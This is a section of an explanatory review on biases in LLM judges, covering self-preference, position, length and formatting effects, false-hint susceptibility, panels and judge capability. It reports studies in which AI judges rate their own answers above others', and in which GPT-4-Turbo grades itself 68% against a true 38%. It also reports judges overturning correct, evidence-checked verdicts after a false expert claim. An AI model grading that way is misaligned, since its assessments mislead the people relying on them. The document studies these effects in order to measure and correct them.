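### Measuring self-preference without an answer key

Most of the answers that LLM judges grade have no key, so researchers need some other estimate of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings and a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if another model from the judge's family wrote it)

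Here, a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely it follows the human ratings, g is its self-preference and f is its preference for its own family. With a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it itself.

Trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to a source text. The effects were small, but most scores lay between 0.9 and 1, where a gap of 0.02 can decide which of two strong models ranks first.

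Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one both when its own was shown first and when it was shown second. They then subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer by one outside model over an equal answer by another, again in both orders, as a baseline.

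Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. The results for four of the twenty mean little, because those models picked the better answer only 51% to 55% of the time even when the gap in quality was wide.

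*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Two recent models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had asked. Each of the eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown without names and in random order. A model's self-preference is the average rank the other seven models gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself. If the others ranked the answer fifth on average and the model ranked it third, the bias is +2 places.

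All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The study also compared the scores that judges gave on a scale from 0 to 5, and counted how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's:

| Judge | Places gained from own judge | Points gained from own judge | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
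| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures give very different results. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers below most of the others, so its win rate suggests no bias, but the outside judges ranked those answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the outside judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it marked every answer strictly.

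Even the first column does not allow a fair comparison between judges, because some had more room than others to raise their own answers. The outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Claude Opus 5 could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. They ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7, so it could raise them by about 3.7 places. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers a win rate of 89.5% against seven competitors, which corresponds to an average rank of about 1.7.

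Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient and found an average bias of 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation. Qwen 3.5 122B was the best of the eight models after two turns and the worst after eight turns. The win rate it gave its own conversations fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but at every length it ranked them higher than the outside judges did.

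### Why the results seem to conflict

Yang and colleagues found that nearly half of their judges favoured other models, while Ansari and colleagues found that every judge favoured itself. The results differ partly because the studies use different baselines. Yang and colleagues compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other answers, whereas Ansari and colleagues compare how a judge treats its own answers with how other judges treat them.

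Suppose a model writes short, plain answers that most judges dislike, although GPT-5 and Gemini score them as equal to longer ones. When the model acts as a judge, it chooses its own answer over a longer one 20% of the time. Other judges choose that answer 10% of the time, and the baseline is 40%. The method of Yang and colleagues subtracts the baseline from the model's rate, which gives a bias of −0.20, against its own answers. Subtracting the other judges' rate instead gives a bias of +0.10, in favour of its own answers.

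Yang and colleagues intended their baseline to remove a judge's general style preferences, but it cannot fully do so. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the one to be chosen. A judge that always picked the same answer in both orders would therefore have a baseline of 0.5, whatever style it preferred. The baseline does correct for judges that choose by position. The two studies also used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

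The results of Roytburg and colleagues are easier to reconcile with those of Ansari and colleagues. Many of the judges Roytburg's team tested were small, older models that voted almost at random when their own answer was wrong, so chance votes made up most of the apparent bias. In the Qwen family, the bias beyond chance grew with model size. The clear self-preference that Ansari's team found in much stronger models from 2026 fits that trend.

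In a fixed-answer comparison, all the judges rank the same text, so differences in answer quality can't explain why a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. But this does not show that the model recognised its own work. Suppose one model's training has led it to treat drug A as the best choice for a condition, while the other seven prefer drug B. It will recommend A when it answers and rank answers that recommend A highly when it judges. Its own answer will gain several places even if it has no way of telling who wrote it.

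The model might also be right about drug A. Ansari and colleagues published before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so their study cannot show whether the model that wrote an answer or the outside judges came closer to good medical practice. They describe the effect as a model's affinity for its own output and avoid calling it recognition.

This distinction hardly matters for a leaderboard, because a model that judges its own answers ranks higher under either explanation. Anyone trying to remove the bias does need to know which explanation applies, since rewriting an answer may hide its author's style but the answer will still recommend drug A.

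### Evidence for the possible causes

One proposed cause is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from itself or a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges also give such text higher marks. It used four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge marked its own answers.

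Across 9,312 judgements, answers from every family did better when the judge came from the same family. The gain ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. The choice of baseline again affected the measured bias. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported other families' answers, while the Yi judge supported Yi's 0.4 points less, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from a judge of their own family.

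On average, the judges gave each word about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When the researchers added this measure of predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability may therefore explain much of the preference, but the correlation does not prove it, because shared training could make an answer both easier to predict and closer to what the judge treats as good. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

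Shared errors are another likely cause, at least on questions with a correct answer. If a judge's own working on the bookstore question ends at 295 dollars, it will tend to accept 295 and reject 115, regardless of which model wrote them. The baseline that Roytburg and colleagues use does not rule this out, because it matches the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, which may contain a different mistake. Some of the 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 could therefore come from the judge repeating its own error. Comparing the judge's answer with another model's answer that contains the same error would show how much.

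Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

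Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. But the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. With those two judges included, it was 0.181 points, although this was no longer significant when the analysis let the effect vary between judges.

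This result suggests that self-preference depends on how an answer is worded. None of the models had written the sentences on the list, so a judge had little reason to find the text of its own selections more predictable than that of the others. The result is therefore weak evidence against familiarity, although Chae and colleagues count it as evidence because a judge should find its own selections the most familiar. It is stronger evidence against shared taste, because on this task the models did not give higher ratings to the kind of selection they made themselves.

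In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other label, regardless of which model had made it. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised the score above the unlabelled rating and the other label lowered it. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

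Panickssery and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. When they swapped the source labels on summaries from one of their two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference for these two models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

Labels cannot explain the preference that Ansari and colleagues measured, because their judges saw no names. When the researchers printed each model's name beside its answer on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This need not contradict the result of Chae and colleagues, because their label, "Your own selection", identifies the author directly. A judge has to recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, and it may not if its training data contain little about its own release.

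The evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Telling a judge that an answer is its own can raise the score, but judges also favour their own answers without being told. They could do this without recognising the answers, because the wording is familiar or the answers match their beliefs.

### Remedies and their measured effects

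Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on MATH500 and MMLU, and that models trained to reason at length reduced it further. The relative improvement was larger on maths and code than on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning with their correction and found no consistent benefit, with self-preference rising in the Qwen models and on MMLU overall. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly on their pairs of equal answers.

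These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a judge detect mistakes. The judge would then choose wrong answers less often, including its own, but its extra preference for its own work would change little. When two answers are of equal quality, there may be no mistake to detect.

Hiding authorship is easy, and the 0.43-point effect of an explicit label is a good reason to keep phrases such as "your own answer" out of a judge's prompt. But removing model names does little. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the full bias was present without names, and adding them reduced it by about 8%. Disguising an answer's style might do more. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the gap between the judge's score for its own answer and an independent "gold" judgement, and found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's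 later training affected it.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these five choices won overall. The idea is that one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, should be less likely to decide all five choices than a single overall verdict. On four models with high self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average and left the judges about as good as before at spotting clearly better answers. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three models averaged about 19%.

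When human ratings exist for some of the answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend estimating a judge's self-preference and subtracting it from the scores. Otherwise, they suggest a panel of judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Family preference does not account for all of this difference, since dropping one family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. The average family gain of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2, although the gain and the gaps do not measure quite the same thing.

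A model from the candidate's own family is also a biased judge of the candidate's answers. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show how much a model favours the other model in its family. The two OpenAI judges had the largest self-preference of the eight, and Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

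A large panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. With eight judges, a model's own vote improves its average rank by one eighth of its bias. That improvement is 0.15 places for the average model and 0.37 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This can change the order. Over all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's own vote, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 4.67 and Claude Sonnet 5 moves ahead with 4.47.

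## Biases toward position, length, style and suggestion

Judges can favor answers they wrote themselves (self-preference), and they can also react to an answer's position in the prompt, its length, its formatting, and hints about which verdict to give. A judge is biased in this way when a feature that should not matter changes its verdict.

A judge's bias toward a feature such as position or length distorts a ranking of models only if that feature is more common in some models' answers than in others'. Shuffling the order of the answers largely prevents this distortion when a judge favours the first answer, but a bias toward long answers consistently favours the models that write them.

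### Changing one feature at a time

The standard test for bias is to change one feature, keep everything else the same, and count how often the judge's verdict flips. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this test for twelve biases. In one example, the question asks for the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), which is 6 + 5 = 11, and the judge picks the better of two answers that both reach 11. Another model then rewrites one answer, for instance by adding chatty filler, and the judge chooses again.

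The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. Because a judge's verdict may also vary between runs of the same prompt, Ye and colleagues reran the unaltered prompt as a control. ChatGPT kept its verdict on 90.6% of pairs in the control, but on only 56.6% when the two answers were swapped. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 85.6% and 81.8%, so most of its changed verdicts after the swap could have been random.

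These judges ran at temperature 0.7, but the control is still necessary at temperature 0, where Ayyagari also found unstable verdicts.

### Position

A judge with position bias may change its verdict when two answers swap places. For example, it might pick the correct answer, that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, when it comes first, but pick the wrong one when the order is reversed. Norman and colleagues cite early studies in which swapping the order flipped 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own 2026 tests of 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench.

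Norman and colleagues also measured whether the flips favoured one position, which a flip rate does not show. They put each answer in both positions and calculated how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, so rerunning it with the answers in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

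Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from even on MT-Bench. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which order affected Haiku's choice. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. On the same data, order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice on 142 pairs.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias. Soumik showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. No judge scored above 0.04 on this scale, which runs from −1 to 1. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Norman and colleagues found to be 12.5 percentage points from an even split, or about 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. The results probably differ because a judge can see that two identical texts match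 and declare a tie. The test therefore reveals little about close calls between different answers.

The way evaluators read a judge's verdict can also inflate measured position bias. To save time, some check which verdict the judge is most likely to begin its reply with, instead of letting it write the reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this shortcut raised measured position bias by as much as 42 points, while accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. Some judges do not begin their replies with a verdict, and when the shortcut forced one from them, it returned whichever answer came first.

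The usual correction for position bias is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, and to record a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Swapping the order does not correct length and formatting biases, because each answer's length and formatting stay the same.

Order swapping can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik tried it on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. LLMBar counts every tie as an error. The effect would be much smaller on a leaderboard that gives half a point for a tie, since one win and one loss also average to half a point.

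### Length

To test for length bias, researchers pad an answer without improving it. For the dot product, one answer gives the two multiplications and the sum in one line, and the other adds a paragraph explaining that a negative times a negative is positive. Early judges were known for preferring longer answers. In tests by Ye and colleagues, padding changed 2% to 12% of verdicts, and some judges disfavored the padded answers.

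Soumik's test used 50 pairs of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had tried to expand a short answer without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The table shows the results for length and formatting. A positive score means the judge favoured the longer answer, or the one formatted in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
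|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, but its −0.12 is a margin of six pairs, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one.

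Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that Claude and GPT-4o reward completeness rather than length. The evidence is weaker for the other three, because a judge that favored long answers would also choose the complete ones.

Norman and colleagues found hardly any length bias in 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Soumik's pairs were meant to be equally good, so a slight preference for length could decide many of them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed string of harmless padding and found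 less length bias in stronger judges, from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B down to roughly 0.13 for recent MiniMax models.

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains it, the evaluator first fits a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts on each model. In simplified form:

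P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + q + c × d))

Here s is the model's strength relative to the baseline model, q depends on the question, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and c is the effect of length on the verdict. The evaluator then sets d to 0, recalculates the probability for every question, and averages the results. If s = 0.2, q = 0 and c × d = 0.65, the model wins 70% of the time, but with d set to 0 it would win 55%.

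This adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. But models could still raise their scores by changing the length of their answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on whether it was told to write shorter or longer answers.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always 300 words longer than the baseline's, the data cannot be used to tell whether it wins because of s or c. AlpacaEval does not check for this. The adjustment also does not remove the effects of position or formatting.

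### Formatting and tone

A formatting test gives the judge two answers with the same content but different formatting. For the bookstore question, one answer could be the sentence "The books cost 100, 90 and 90 dollars, so the total is 280", and the other could list the three subtotals in bullets with the total in bold. Soumik built 50 such pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

Of the features Soumik tested, markdown had the largest effect on every judge except Llama, on which length had a slightly larger effect. The effect of markdown was strongest for technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on maths, but scored +0.25 and 0 on creative writing. GPT-4o favoured plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45.

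Two people, one of them Soumik, also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, against 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The sample is small, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But even at the top of the margin of error, about 70%, the human rate is well below both Gemini rates. All five judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

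Tone had a large effect on LLM judges in 2024. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, fearful or otherwise emotional tone without changing their correctness. The six judges kept their verdicts on only 65% to 80% of pairs, compared with at least 97% when the answers were left unchanged. They generally gave emotional answers lower marks.

### Which corrections improved the verdicts

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting the uncorrected prompt as one of them. The others included order swapping, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and several kinds of voting. The "combined" strategy in the table uses order swapping, a rubric and reasoning together. The figures are agreement rates with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs, ties included:

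| Judge | No correction | Order swapping | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

With 20 combinations of judge and strategy, some will look significant by chance, so Soumik applied a stricter threshold. The combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash met it under both of the paper's statistical tests. Claude's gain from reasoning first met it under a regression but not under a simpler test of paired verdicts, which may be why Soumik reports three surviving gains in one place and two in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gain from any strategy. On LLMBar, reasoning first raised Claude's accuracy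 from 74% to 87%.

Strategies that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. Under the combined strategy, four of the five judges shifted towards preferring longer answers, with GPT-4o going from −0.04 to +0.28, and Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Having the judges reason first reduced the markdown preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No strategy reduced length bias across all the judges.

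Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain came from calling more ties. People had called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini did so for only 4% without correction and 16% with the combined strategy. This increase would have raised its agreement even if its other verdicts had not improved. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 24% to 12%.

### Hints from outside the answer

Suggestions in the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. When Ye and colleagues told judges that 90% of people believed one answer was better, the judges kept their original verdicts on 61% to 79% of pairs, compared with 86% to 93% when nothing changed. In another test, they added a fake citation to one answer, such as an invented book on basic arithmetic to support an answer about the dot product. Judges then kept their verdicts on 66% to 87% of pairs.

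*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that judges' scores for a document shifted when only its filename changed, and that the shift often depended on the combination of document and name. The paper suggests scrambling such labels before judging.

A judge can be swayed by a hint even when it has tools to check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*. In one case, an AI agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 rows, and answered with confidence 0.99 that the task had succeeded. The researchers then added a false statement that an expert had verified the agent's failure. The judge found the same 200 rows and wrote that they strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and reversed its verdict, answering with confidence 0.70 that the task had failed.

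Across five datasets, a false hint from an expert reversed 26% of correct verdicts. For individual combinations of judge and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% to 77% and averaged 31%. A weak hint, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, reversed 8%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, although Brown and colleagues reduced this variation by taking the majority of three verdicts each time.

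The hint always contradicted the judge's first verdict. The last two columns show the judge's accuracy if the hint appears only when that verdict was right, and if it appears every time:

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy without hint | Hint only when judge was right | Hint every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
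| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without hints and the least accurate when hints targeted its correct verdicts. Sonnet's resistance to hints may be partly due to self-preference, because it produced the work under review in two of the five datasets.

An expert's opinion is normally evidence, so a judge that gives it some weight is not necessarily biased. The database case is harder to defend, because the judge had already checked the facts that the expert was supposed to have checked. According to a panel of three models, in 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then overrode it.

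In a separate task, Sonnet marked which types of error were present. Telling it that the errors existed had two to three times the effect of asking it to check for them, and a claim from a domain expert had about twice the effect of the same claim from an earlier LLM judge.

The best fix was one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should rely on the evidence. In a test on Sonnet, this cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the hint corrected from 30% to 12%. An evaluator who has no reason to trust earlier reviews can more simply leave them out of the prompt.

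### Panels of judges

In a panel, several judges evaluate the same answers, and their verdicts are combined by majority vote or average score. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. If the judges make independent errors, adding judges makes the majority more reliable. Opposite biases can also cancel, as when one judge favors long answers and another favors short ones. But a panel keeps any bias its judges share, such as the strong preference for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

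Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. At the same correlation, the result stays below 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges are added.

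The panel of nine judges scored 72.0% on the first dataset, where its best member scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

However, an evaluator without human labels cannot know in advance which judge is best. On the first dataset, the panel still did better than the nine judges' average of about 67.5%, which is the score to expect from picking a judge at random.

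*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang found that taking five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### When length and formatting are merits

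Length and formatting should sometimes affect the verdict, although correcting for them assumes otherwise. A longer answer may contain a necessary warning, and a numbered list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates a win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, and the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length.

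The length-controlled win rate removes the effect of length whether the extra text is useful information or padding. In the example above, length contributed 0.65 to the formula. If 0.25 of that came from useful information and 0.40 from padding, a fair win rate would be about 61%, which is lower than the raw 70% but higher than the corrected 55%.

Correcting for length bias can make a model less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the length signal from reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and tested whether they still scored correct maths solutions above incorrect ones. When the correct solution was longer, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but another's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. When the correct solution was shorter, the second model's accuracy also fell, from 49.5% to 45.8%. The correction had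 evidently removed something that model needed to recognise correct answers.

The objection is therefore sound, but it does not justify leaving the scores uncorrected. Removing the effect of length made AlpacaEval's ranking more like Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had given length too much weight. If the judge had given length only as much weight as Chatbot Arena's voters did, the correction should have made the two rankings less alike.

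It is better to correct a judge toward the preference of the people who will read the answers than toward 50%. In Soumik's small comparison, people chose markdown slightly more than half the time, so correcting every judge to 50% would go slightly too far. Gemini 2.5 Pro would need a large correction and GPT-4o almost none.

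## Whether a judge must be as capable as the model it grades

A judge without these biases will still give wrong verdicts if it can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. The capability requirement is the claim that a judge must be at least as capable as the models it grades. Whether this is true depends on what "capable" means.

### What "capable" can mean

Saying that a judge must be "as capable" as the model it grades can mean three things. In the broadest sense, the judge must do at least as well as the model on wide-ranging tests of ability. In a narrower sense, it must be able to answer the particular question itself. In the narrowest sense, it must be able to tell whether the particular answer is correct.

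A judge that can check an answer will give the right verdict even if it could not have produced the answer itself. If it cannot check the answer, it is guessing. A judge that can solve the question may still give the wrong verdict. GPT-4 reached the correct total of 280 dollars for the bookstore question when it worked alone, but it endorsed 295 dollars when it was shown that answer.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A solver who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find that 83 works, but a judge can check the answer "83 and 97" with one multiplication. White and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of LLM judges, make an exception for problems that leading models find hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check.

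Now suppose the model replies that no such numbers exist. The reply is wrong, but it gives the judge nothing to multiply, so the judge has to find a factor itself. A judge has to solve the problem when the answer contains nothing that the judge can test independently.

How capable a judge must be can depend heavily on what the reply contains. In one of LiveBench's zebra puzzles, three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks, and the Chinese person is between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. The task is to find the Thai person's hobby. If the reply is only "filmmaking", the judge has to solve the whole puzzle to check it, but if the reply also gives the full arrangement, the judge can test it against the three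 clues one at a time.

A program can do most easy checks, which weakens them as an objection to requiring that a judge be as capable as the model it grades. One line of code multiplies 83 by 97, and a short script tests a seating order against its clues. Evaluators mostly use judges when they have no such check. Some easy checks are exceptions. For example, deciding whether a quoted passage supports a claim is easier than finding the passage, but a program cannot do it reliably.

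### The argument from hard questions

The case for a capable judge has three premises:

1. Without an answer key, judging whether an answer is correct often means solving the problem.
2. A judge that cannot solve a problem is more likely to misjudge answers to it, so its errors are concentrated on the hardest questions.
3. The models most worth testing are newer than the available judges.

If all three premises hold, judges are least reliable on the questions that separate the best models. The 8,051 example suggests that a judge must solve the problem itself mainly when the reply is a bare answer or an argument whose flaw is hard to spot. Whether the other two premises hold is an empirical question.

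White and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model that struggles with a question also struggles to judge answers to it. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 model, mark its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus as correct or incorrect. Using a prompt based on MT-Bench's, they told it to consider only correctness and to explain its judgment before giving the mark. The questions were zebra puzzles and problems from three school mathematics competitions (the American AMC12 and AIME, and the British SMC).

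| Questions | Answers from | True score | Score from the judge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 64% | 38% |
| AMC12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56% | 43% | 39% |
| AIME | GPT-4-Turbo | 14% | 36% | 21% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 7% | 17% | 10% |
| SMC | GPT-4-Turbo | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 53% | 29% |
| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4-Turbo | 38% | 68% | 42% |
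| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34% | 52% | 46% |

GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 38% to 46% of the answers on AMC12 and the zebra puzzles. On the puzzles, it gave itself 68% when its true score was 38%, and it misjudged 42 of every 100 answers. To reach a score of 68 with 42 errors, it must have passed 36 of its 62 wrong answers (58%) and failed 6 of its 38 correct ones.

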